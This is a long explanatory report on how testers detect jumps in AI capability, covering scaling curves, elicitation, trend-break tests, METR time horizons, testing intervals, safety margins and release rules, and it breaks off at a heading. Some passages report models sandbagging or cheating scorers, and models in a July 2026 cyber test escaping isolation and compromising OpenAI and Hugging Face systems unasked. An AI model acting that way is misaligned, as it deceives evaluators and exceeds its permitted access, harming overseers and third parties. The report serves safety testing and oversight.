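Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, ran at least that many attempts (2¹⁴) on each problem for this reason. Rylan Schaeffer, who had led the 2023 critique, also led this study. It used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at several stages of training. The problems were 128 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers fitted the curve

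−log(pass@k) = E + A / C^α,

where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, C is the computation used in training, and E, A and α are constants fitted separately for each k.

E limits the success rate, however much computation is used. On GSM8K, E was about 2 for a single attempt and practically zero by 100 attempts. The exponent α rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000. Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the second term by about 24% with one attempt and about 58% with 10,000. Two testers with the same models and problems could disagree about how fast the models are improving because one allows more attempts.

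The curve predicted the largest model reliably only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth as much computation, or a thirtieth when k was 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting success from the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution, which is above zero even for a model that never solves the problem. These forecasts were about as accurate overall, but the fitted constants stabilised much earlier, with models trained using as little as a hundred-thousandth of the target model's computation. These results come from one old family of models and two sets of mathematics problems.

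Running 16,000 attempts is practical when a small model answers a short question, but not when each attempt takes an agent all day. If a tester can run only a few attempts and none succeed, the tester should also report the highest success rate compatible with that result. For example, no successes in 20 independent attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. If the next model succeeds three times in 20, the difference could easily be due to chance.

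### Old abilities and new set-ups

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, attempts and training that a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. Changing any of these can change the score. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20, so a tester who allows one attempt in one round and 20 in the next will see an apparent jump. With tools, a model can run its code and correct the errors instead of having to get it right the first time. The wording of a prompt can matter as much, as it did when Yang and Wang asked Claude Opus 5 about impossible beam designs.

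*Fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen examples, can teach a model the answer format the scorer requires or make it refuse less often. It can also teach new skills, but if a few dozen examples are enough to raise the score on new test items from 5% to 60%, the model probably had most of the ability already.

The cleanest way to separate better elicitation from a better model is to run both models in both set-ups. Suppose the results are these:

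| | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 45% |
| New model | 30% | 60% |

The score triples from 20% in the old model's original report to 60% in the new model's report, but the old model scores 45% when tested in the new set-up. The new model leads by 10 points when both are tested in the old set-up and by 15 when both are tested in the new one. The old model's 25-point gain is real ability that was missing from the original report, so anyone who relied on that report to call the old model safe has to reassess the model.

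This comparison is often impossible a year later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replaced its test tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimates results for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some of the oldest would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

Extra spending can also look like progress if newer models use far more computation per task. A discussion of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests a simple check: whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the measure of ability. If it does, more of the gain may be due to spending. Redwood's own conclusion, stated in the title, is that most recent progress probably has another source.

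A low score is evidence of low ability only if the tester has tried to raise it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff do this. They first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, choose the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Keeping the two sets apart prevents them from tuning the set-up to the test. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough *tokens*, the fragments of text it reads and writes, to finish its work. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

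Other testers can also raise the budget and see whether the score levels off. If it does, more budget is unlikely to change the verdict. If the score is still rising at the highest budget they can use, they should report it as a lower bound on ability.

A model might also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped establish that this was unlikely, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence that the scores were not misleading. However, a model's written reasoning may leave things out, and the checklist depends on the developer's honesty.

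Cheating can produce a false jump in capability. If a new model finds a way to fool an automatic scorer, its score rises sharply without any gain in the ability the test is meant to measure. METR's staff use language models, keyword searches and their own reading to flag suspicious runs. Several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores.

### Testing for a break in the trend

If a rise survives these checks, the tester still has to compare it with the earlier trend. The simplest test fits a straight line to the earlier scores and asks how far the new score lies from it. With 95% confidence, a new score that follows the old trend should fall within this margin of the line:

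t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here, s is the typical scatter of the earlier scores around the line, n is the number of earlier scores, xᵢ are their dates, x̄ is the average date, and x is the date of the new test. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when n is small.

Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year, and a tester has six quarterly scores with a scatter of 3 points. For the next quarter, t is 2.78 and the margin is 11.4 points, so the tester could call the seventh score a break only if it were almost ten months ahead of the trend. If the seventh model really is 8 points above the trend, or nearly seven months ahead, the tester will detect this only about one time in three. With 20 earlier scores, the margin shrinks to 7 points and the chance of detection rises to about 63%.

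The test also assumes the tester chose the date in advance. Anyone who searches a series for its sharpest bend will find one. In the online discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one participant checks for a change by asking whether two joined lines fit better than one. Another objects that the extra parameter guarantees a better fit. This is true of the data used for fitting, but a spurious bend shouldn't improve predictions of later data.

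Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses predictions to tell a real jump from an artefact of the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compared eight curves on four measures of progress. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest few models, used it to predict all the later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. They had chosen in advance to rank the curves by their prediction errors over the following six months.

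Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's own index of many benchmarks, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics tests. Two separate lines fit the data best overall, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the analysis supports a speed-up but doesn't establish which curve it followed.

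On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions, in which case this kind of ability may not have accelerated. But the analysis could also easily have missed a break, because the measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

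The three measures that accelerated all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Their acceleration could also be an artefact of how people build tests. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that researchers design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, which may make two measures accelerate together. Agreement between Epoch's index and METR's time horizon is therefore weaker evidence of a real jump than agreement between unrelated measures would be. WeirdML did not accelerate, which supports this concern, but only weakly because it had so little data.

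A break suspected on weak evidence can still turn out to be real, so the suspicion is a good reason to test again sooner. *METR time horizons now 10x year* recounts that METR's original report noted progress might have sped up in 2024, but this was speculative because it rested on only six data points. The larger set of tasks in January 2026 supported it.

### METR's time horizons

The *50% time horizon* of an AI agent is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. It measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays experts to attempt the task and averages the times of the successful attempts.

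To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(α/β). If α is 6 and β is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. The agent's chance is 73% on a 32-minute task and 27% on a 128-minute one. Raising α to 7 doubles the horizon.

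Whether a result counts as a jump depends on the baseline trend. METR's 2026 estimate is that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Its older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, so a year later the older trend predicts about 16 hours and the newer one about 50. A model with a 40-hour horizon would be far above the older trend but slightly below the newer one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher notes that the trend from 2019 through 2025, which was close to the slower one, would have implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher's own software engineering forecasts, made only a month earlier, already felt much too conservative.

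The estimated doubling time is more robust than the estimate of any single model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A systematic error in the human times shifts every model's horizon together, so the growth rate stays the same. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and correcting them could change the doubling time.

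The measure gives little information about work unlike METR's tasks. METR notes that agents do worse on messier jobs, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, describes the resulting horizons as summaries specific to one benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. This is a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to an agent, though it doesn't refute METR's trend on software tasks, since the tasks differ.

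Even within the right field, a model with a two-hour time horizon can perform unevenly on tasks of about that length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and then finds the values that best reproduce all the scores through the formula

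score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on that benchmark. Because models share benchmarks, the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The index's units are arbitrary, and GPT-5 scores 150 on the current scale.

In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 and judged this to be ahead of the earlier trend. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch had reported in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress at that rate, which is too small to establish a break in the trend on its own. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score within days, which makes an error in one model's results a less likely explanation.

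The average hides large differences between benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 gained little over Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and a great deal on others, including a test of remote freelance work. Opus 5.5 remained ahead on two benchmarks in which a judge evaluates the finished work. A tester looking for a jump should examine each benchmark separately, since a large gain on one may barely move the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

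A short series of data points can fit more than one explanation, as a dispute about Anthropic's models shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that the models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), an online commentator refitted METR's graph, which uses a variant of the Epoch index, and found that the points also matched well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before.

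According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right. Both readings include a steeper trend, but they differ on how much of the gain will repeat, which matters for forecasting the next model.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, also called *log-perplexity*, avoids several of these problems. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the next token of real text. It has no pass mark, so it can't create a threshold. Testers usually measure it on a *base model*, before any training to follow instructions, and without tools or repeated attempts.

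OpenAI published this figure in November 2026 for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that its best model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

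This is striking evidence of a change inside one company, but it covers only one kind of text, and the steeper line rests on less than a year of models. It also doesn't show that usefulness is growing seven times as fast. Lewis compares predicting text to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but doesn't improve in proportion to it. If Du and colleagues are right that some abilities appear once the loss passes a certain level, a faster fall in loss would make those abilities appear closer together in time. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures which abilities would appear or when, because the levels that Du and colleagues found apply to other models and other text.

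### Whether any scale has equal units

Lewis's main objection applies to every measure of capability. We can call one advance bigger than another only if each unit on the scale is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No AI measure is known to have this property. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. On the Epoch index, the distances between models depend on the formula that converts ability into scores, and Lewis argues that other formulas could fit the data equally well.

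The choice of scale affects how large a jump in time horizon looks. METR's estimate rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. That gain was larger in hours than all the progress before it, but it was a little over one doubling. A curve that bends sharply upwards in hours can be a straight line in doublings, so apparent acceleration may reflect the choice of scale as much as the models.

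Doublings of a model's time horizon aren't equal gains in capability either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A tester who saw a model's horizon grow across that range could have mistaken a slight improvement for a jump.

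The objection rules out claims such as "this model is twice as capable", but testers can still compare models in other ways. Changing the scale usually doesn't change which of two models ranks higher. It also usually doesn't affect a statement about a specific kind of task, such as "success on four-hour tasks rose from 20% to 70%", which a user can act on directly. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting such success rates alongside the horizons. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time, the result almost matched METR's original trend, so the flat stretch distorts some individual steps far more than the overall trend. To check a claimed break, a tester can repeat the analysis on two or three reasonable scales and report whether the break appears on all of them.

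### When a test runs out of hard items

A test can measure an improvement only if it contains items that the older model fails. Two models that both pass 98% of a benchmark may differ greatly in ability, but the benchmark would not show a jump between them. Similarly, an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is hard to estimate if it succeeds on nearly all the longest tasks. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an upper confidence bound of 60 hours. In May 2026, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Above that level, solving a few more tasks can add many hours to a model's estimated horizon, so a shortage of hard items can also exaggerate a jump.

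Testers can respond by writing harder items, as METR has done. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported its new evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Scores on such tests can still rise, but people have to mark the answers, which limits how many runs a tester can do.

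Calibrating long tasks also takes a lot of expert time. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours each would take 3,200 hours, and models may improve so much that the tasks are easy by the time they are ready. METR fills some gaps with experts' guesses about how long a task would take, which makes the scale less certain for the longest tasks.

When testers add harder items, they should keep some of the old ones and run at least a few models on both sets. Otherwise they can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the new items or the new model. The older models will fail most of the hard items, but later testers need a record of those failures to recognise a jump.

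## Deciding when to test again

A test result describes a model at one moment, so repeating a test every few months is a way of sampling over time. Between two tests, a developer can train a much stronger model, use it internally and release it.

If an ability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(g/d) over a gap of g months. METR currently estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, down from its older estimate of seven.

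| Gap between tests | Growth if the doubling time is 7 months | Growth if it is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10.1 times |

A tester who accepted six-month gaps under the older trend would now have to test about every three months to allow the same growth between tests. These rates come mostly from software tasks. Someone testing whether a model can help with biological weapons needs the rate for that ability, which may be quite different.

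### Setting a safety margin

A tester who wants warning before a model reaches a dangerous level has to raise the alarm somewhere below it. Suppose a model scores just under the alarm level today. The next test starts after an interval I and takes a time T. The developer then needs a time R to respond, for example by adding filters or tightening security. If ability rises at a steady rate r, then by the time the response is in place it will have risen by

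M = r × (I + T + R).

M is the safety margin, and the alarm level should be the dangerous level minus M.

Take a scale that rises 14 points a year, as the Epoch index was doing in September 2026. With tests every six months, a month of testing and two months to respond, the total is nine months and the margin is 10.5 points. Other intervals give these margins:

| Interval between tests | Margin at 14 points a year | Margin at 28 points a year |
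|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.5 | 21.0 |
| 3 months | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 1 month | 4.7 | 9.3 |

Testing six times as often cuts the margin by only a little more than half, because the three months of testing and response remain.

Whether a model sets off the alarm can depend on the assumed pace. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at 190 points on the index. With tests every six months, the alarm level is 179.5 at the slower pace and 169 at the faster one. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, would set off the alarm only at the faster pace. The formula also assumes that scores are exact. If a score might be 3 points too low because of chance or poor elicitation, the alarm level should be 3 points lower.

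Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts a doubling of the pace of progress as one way of crossing the company's threshold for automated research, provided that automation is a plausible cause and even faster progress seems likely to follow. But a tester may be slow to notice the doubling. In the earlier example with six quarterly scores, a new score had to be 11.4 points above the trend to count as a break. If scores rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, they would take about ten months to get that far ahead, and the tester would be using half the necessary margin during that time. It is safer to set the margin for the faster pace until the evidence rules that pace out.

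The formula covers only steady growth, so even a generous margin can fail when ability jumps. If a new model gains 25 points at once, a margin of 21 points is too small, and testing weekly instead of every six months would not make the jump smaller. More frequent tests do shorten the delay before anyone responds. If a jump is equally likely on any day, that delay averages I/2 + T + R, which is six months with tests every six months and three and a half months with monthly tests.

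Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in the scale of training. Anthropic (2026) explains that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, because its methods could not give confident predictions. The company judged the risk to be minimal, since capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and dropped the figure in October 2024. That reasoning would not hold if capabilities jumped, and Anthropic acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

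### What should set off a new test

Jumps tend to coincide with an event, such as a new model or tool, so it makes sense to tie tests to events as well as dates.

A fixed schedule is the easiest rule for outsiders to check, but a short interval can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy required a round of testing every three months. The company finished one round three days late and found that the extra time had improved its elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months, because quarterly rounds had forced staff to prioritize frequency over thoroughness. In the table above, that change adds 3.5 points to the margin at the slower pace and 7 at the faster one. If rushed elicitation lowers scores by more than the added margin, the longer interval is safer.

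Developers have also tied tests to *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Under its first framework, from the same year, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's current policy gives a ninefold rise per year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months and a sixfold one nearly ten. If the pace of progress doubled, both times would halve, so tests tied to effective compute would become more frequent, unlike tests on a fixed schedule.

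Compute is a poor guide to how a model's capabilities change after the main training run. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it needed tests it could run more often because its models were improving more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run.

A developer can test often by running a quick test on every version and a full assessment only when the quick test raises an alarm. Suppose a developer produces 12 versions a year, a full assessment takes four weeks, and a quick test takes a day. Assessing every version in full would take 48 weeks. If the quick test gives a false alarm for one version in ten, this approach would take about seven weeks, plus four for each real alarm.

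The saving is worthwhile only if the cheap test detects changes in the dangerous ability. AI performance is uneven across tasks, so a model's score on a general programming test may not change when the model becomes good at designing pathogens. Each danger therefore needs its own indicator. The developer should also fully assess a random sample of the versions that the cheap test does not flag. Without these assessments, nobody will know how often the cheap test misses a dangerous ability.

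OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how a developer can act on an early signal before confirming it. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI ran more evaluations and announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold. It had extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools before reaching that conclusion. When testing and response overlap like this, the margin depends on the longer of T and R instead of their sum. In the example with six-monthly tests, this reduces the margin from 10.5 points to 9.3.

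A new way of using a model can make old test results obsolete even if the model hasn't changed. For example, tests designed for short sessions can't show what a model will do when it runs for much longer. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that it had built to work on its own for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed, so they paused access and wrote new evaluations.

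### What the frameworks in force require

The leading developers combine several of these triggers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tie assessments mainly to releases and changes in capability, while Anthropic also publishes reports at regular intervals.

| Framework in force | What calls for an assessment | What covers the time between assessments |
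|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Every 3 to 6 months, a report on all released models and some internal ones | An extra analysis when a release is significantly more capable than models already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) | The first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions if a material gain could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable | Alert thresholds set below the critical level |
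| OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Each frontier model planned for release, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and significant changes in how a model is deployed | Automated tests with thresholds fixed in advance, followed by slower expert studies where needed |

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds apply the same idea as the safety margin. They are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and the company says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress is too fast for the margin. But the framework doesn't give a testing interval, a rate of progress or the size of the margin, so an outsider can't calculate whether the margin is large enough. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges it still far from the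 critical level, the company may change the threshold. This is sensible if better evidence shows that the alert was premature, but readers can check the reasoning only if the company publishes the old threshold with the new one.

Anthropic's reports may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. With six months between reports, a reader could be relying on a description that is seven months old. At METR's current rate, time horizons would grow almost fourfold in that time. The extra analyses are meant to fill that gap, but they depend on Anthropic deciding that a model is "significantly" more capable or more risky. For an internal model, the 30-day deadline starts when the company decides this, so slow testing also delays the deadline.

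All three companies therefore need a quick test to decide whether a longer one is due. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks for this, among other evidence, and may add light versions of its tests for specific dangers. The light versions matter most for a capability spike, which can barely change scores on general benchmarks.

### Rerunning old tests after an update

An update requires both old and new tests. Rerunning the old tests can reveal whether the update damaged abilities that the previous version had, but those tests may be too easy for the new version or may not cover its new abilities.

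Suppose version 3 of a model misread 39 of firm A's 1,000 leases, and version 4 misreads 35 of the same leases. Version 4 may have corrected four mistakes and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 30 and made 26 new ones. In the second case, the firm's lawyers will meet errors in kinds of lease they had learned to trust the model to read. The firm can tell the two cases apart only by rerunning the same leases and comparing the results one by one.

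Some of those 26 new mistakes may be due to chance. To find out, the tester can run version 3 on the leases again. If it now misreads about 25 that it read correctly the first time, the model's ordinary inconsistency is enough to explain the new mistakes. If it misreads only two, the update has almost certainly broken something, and the tester should look for what the 26 leases have in common.

A rerun also checks whether earlier fixes still work. But developers often train on the failures testers report, so passing the original item may show only that the model learned that item. The tester should rerun the original item with a few new variants.

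### The biology threshold and Claude Mythos 5.2

The margin formula requires a dangerous level on the same scale as the test scores, and for biological weapons there often isn't one. Anthropic's higher biology threshold covers weapons whose effects could be as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if it can replace the expertise whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons, so that a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

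Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below this threshold in November 2026, but the model's results lend some support to Mowshowitz's doubt that such tests would catch a step change in advance. In the exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, the estimated time needed to reproduce the work without the model had nearly doubled since Claude Opus 5.5, to 15 working days. Another rise of the same proportion would bring it to about 27 days. Anthropic has not said whether that would cross the threshold, and without a defined dangerous level, nobody can tell how many more such rises it would take to reach one.

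The exercise was also small. Even if all 16 participants had worked separately and none had produced a feasible plan, the success rate among similar participants could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. A sharp improvement in the next model could turn a run of failures into several successes, with no intermediate result as a warning.

Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It gave up prespecified tests in 2024, partly because they might miss new risks or set off alarms too early. Those are real drawbacks if a single number decides the outcome, but a number could instead trigger further testing. For example, Anthropic could announce in advance that a feasibility score of 5 out of 10 or a reproduction time of 25 days will lead to a larger study. Experts would still make the final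 judgement, but they could not tighten the criteria for further testing after seeing the results.

Such a rule becomes more necessary as the judgements get harder. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### When testers have only days

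Outside testers often can't choose when to test or for how long. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Developers often gave them a single usage-capped connection, which they had to share with other testers.

If the cap allows 50 long runs a day, a tester can complete 250 in five days. If none fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2%. Four weeks would allow 1,400 runs, which would lower the bound to 0.2% if none failed. Losing time for elicitation is probably worse than having a looser bound, since METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to test a model properly. A tester with only five days should list the tools and prompting methods it had no time to try, because a low score may be due to their absence.

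Money also limits testing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, with serious, unpublished software flaws. He said the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and a model that failed on all 20 could still succeed on up to 14% of similar flaws.

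Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these limits to testers' need to stay on good terms with developers, who give access voluntarily. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. This could give the four groups more time with OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI still chooses whom to admit.

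### Testing during training

Some testers argue that the weeks before release are the wrong time to test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a capable model with bad aims could already do damage during training or internal tests.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent this.

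The incident also complicates the case for earlier testing, because the models did the damage during a test. Full elicitation measures a dangerous ability more accurately, but it also makes the model more likely to use that ability. Developers therefore need to choose the order of their tests carefully. They can first check, with safeguards on, whether a model tries to exceed its instructions, and reduce the safeguards only after proving that the isolation works.

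After the breach, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind while using smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. By late September, OpenAI had concluded in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards success.

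Testing during training shortens the interval I and lets a developer stop a run partway through a jump. If ability rises by a similar amount with each doubling of compute, a developer can test at each doubling. Going from 1% of the planned compute to all of it takes about seven doublings, so seven or eight tests would cover most of the run. An unfinished model's scores will tend to be too low, because later training and better tools can bring out abilities it doesn't yet show, so its alarm level should be lower.

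Monitoring can shorten the delay much further. OpenAI now runs detectors on its most capable models whenever they train or are evaluated with tools, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. But a monitor detects only what a model does, so it will miss a dangerous ability that the model has gained but not yet used. Chan thinks earlier tests, stronger isolation and monitoring all help, but that none of them solves the problem of containing a system much smarter than the people trying to contain it.

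## Deciding on release when the tests leave gaps

Even good tests and monitoring miss some failures, so anyone deciding whether to release a model has incomplete evidence. They can calculate an acceptable failure rate and how much testing it takes to support the claim that the model stays within it, but they need other safeguards against failures that nobody has looked for.

### Setting an acceptable failure rate

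The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm one failure does and how often people will use the model. If B is the loss an organisation will accept in a year, N the number of uses and L the cost of a failure, the highest acceptable rate is

p = B / (N × L).

Suppose the third law firm reviews 5,000 leases a year, 50 of them with an option to buy, and misreading one of those 50 costs $20,000. If the partners will accept an expected loss of $10,000 a year, the model may misread 10,000/(50 × 20,000), or 1%, of the option leases. An insurer that covered 100 such firms and accepted the same total loss would need a rate of 0.01%. By the rule of three, the firm needs about 300 tests without a misreading, and the insurer needs about 30,000.

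This works when money can compensate for the loss. If one failure could kill thousands of people, the acceptable failure rate is far below any rate a tester could measure.

### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

An *acceptance rule* sets the number of test items, the most failures a model may have and still pass, and the way to score disputed answers. Testers should write it down before they see any results, because afterwards they can too easily excuse the one failure that matters by blaming a poor scan or an ambiguous clause.

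Any rule based on a sample can lead to releasing a bad model or holding back a good one. The table compares two rules for the firm's 1% limit.

| True share of option leases misread | Chance of passing if the rule allows no misreadings in 300 | Chance of passing if it allows up to 5 in 1,050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 0.3% | 41% | 90% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

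Both rules nearly always stop a model that misreads 1% or more of leases. But a model that misreads 0.3%, well below the limit, fails the 300-lease test 59% of the time and the 1,050-lease test only 10% of the time.

With 300 leases, the firm can reduce the risk of one error only by increasing the risk of the other. Allowing one misreading would raise the chance of passing the good model from 41% to 77%, but also raise the chance of passing a model at the 1% limit from 5% to 20%. More tests would help, but 300 option leases are already six years' worth, and 1,050 would take 21 years. The firm should probably keep the strict rule, because wrongly rejecting a model means only that lawyers go on reading 50 leases a year themselves. For standard leases, where a mistake costs $100 and the model would save far more work, a looser rule makes sense.

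### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

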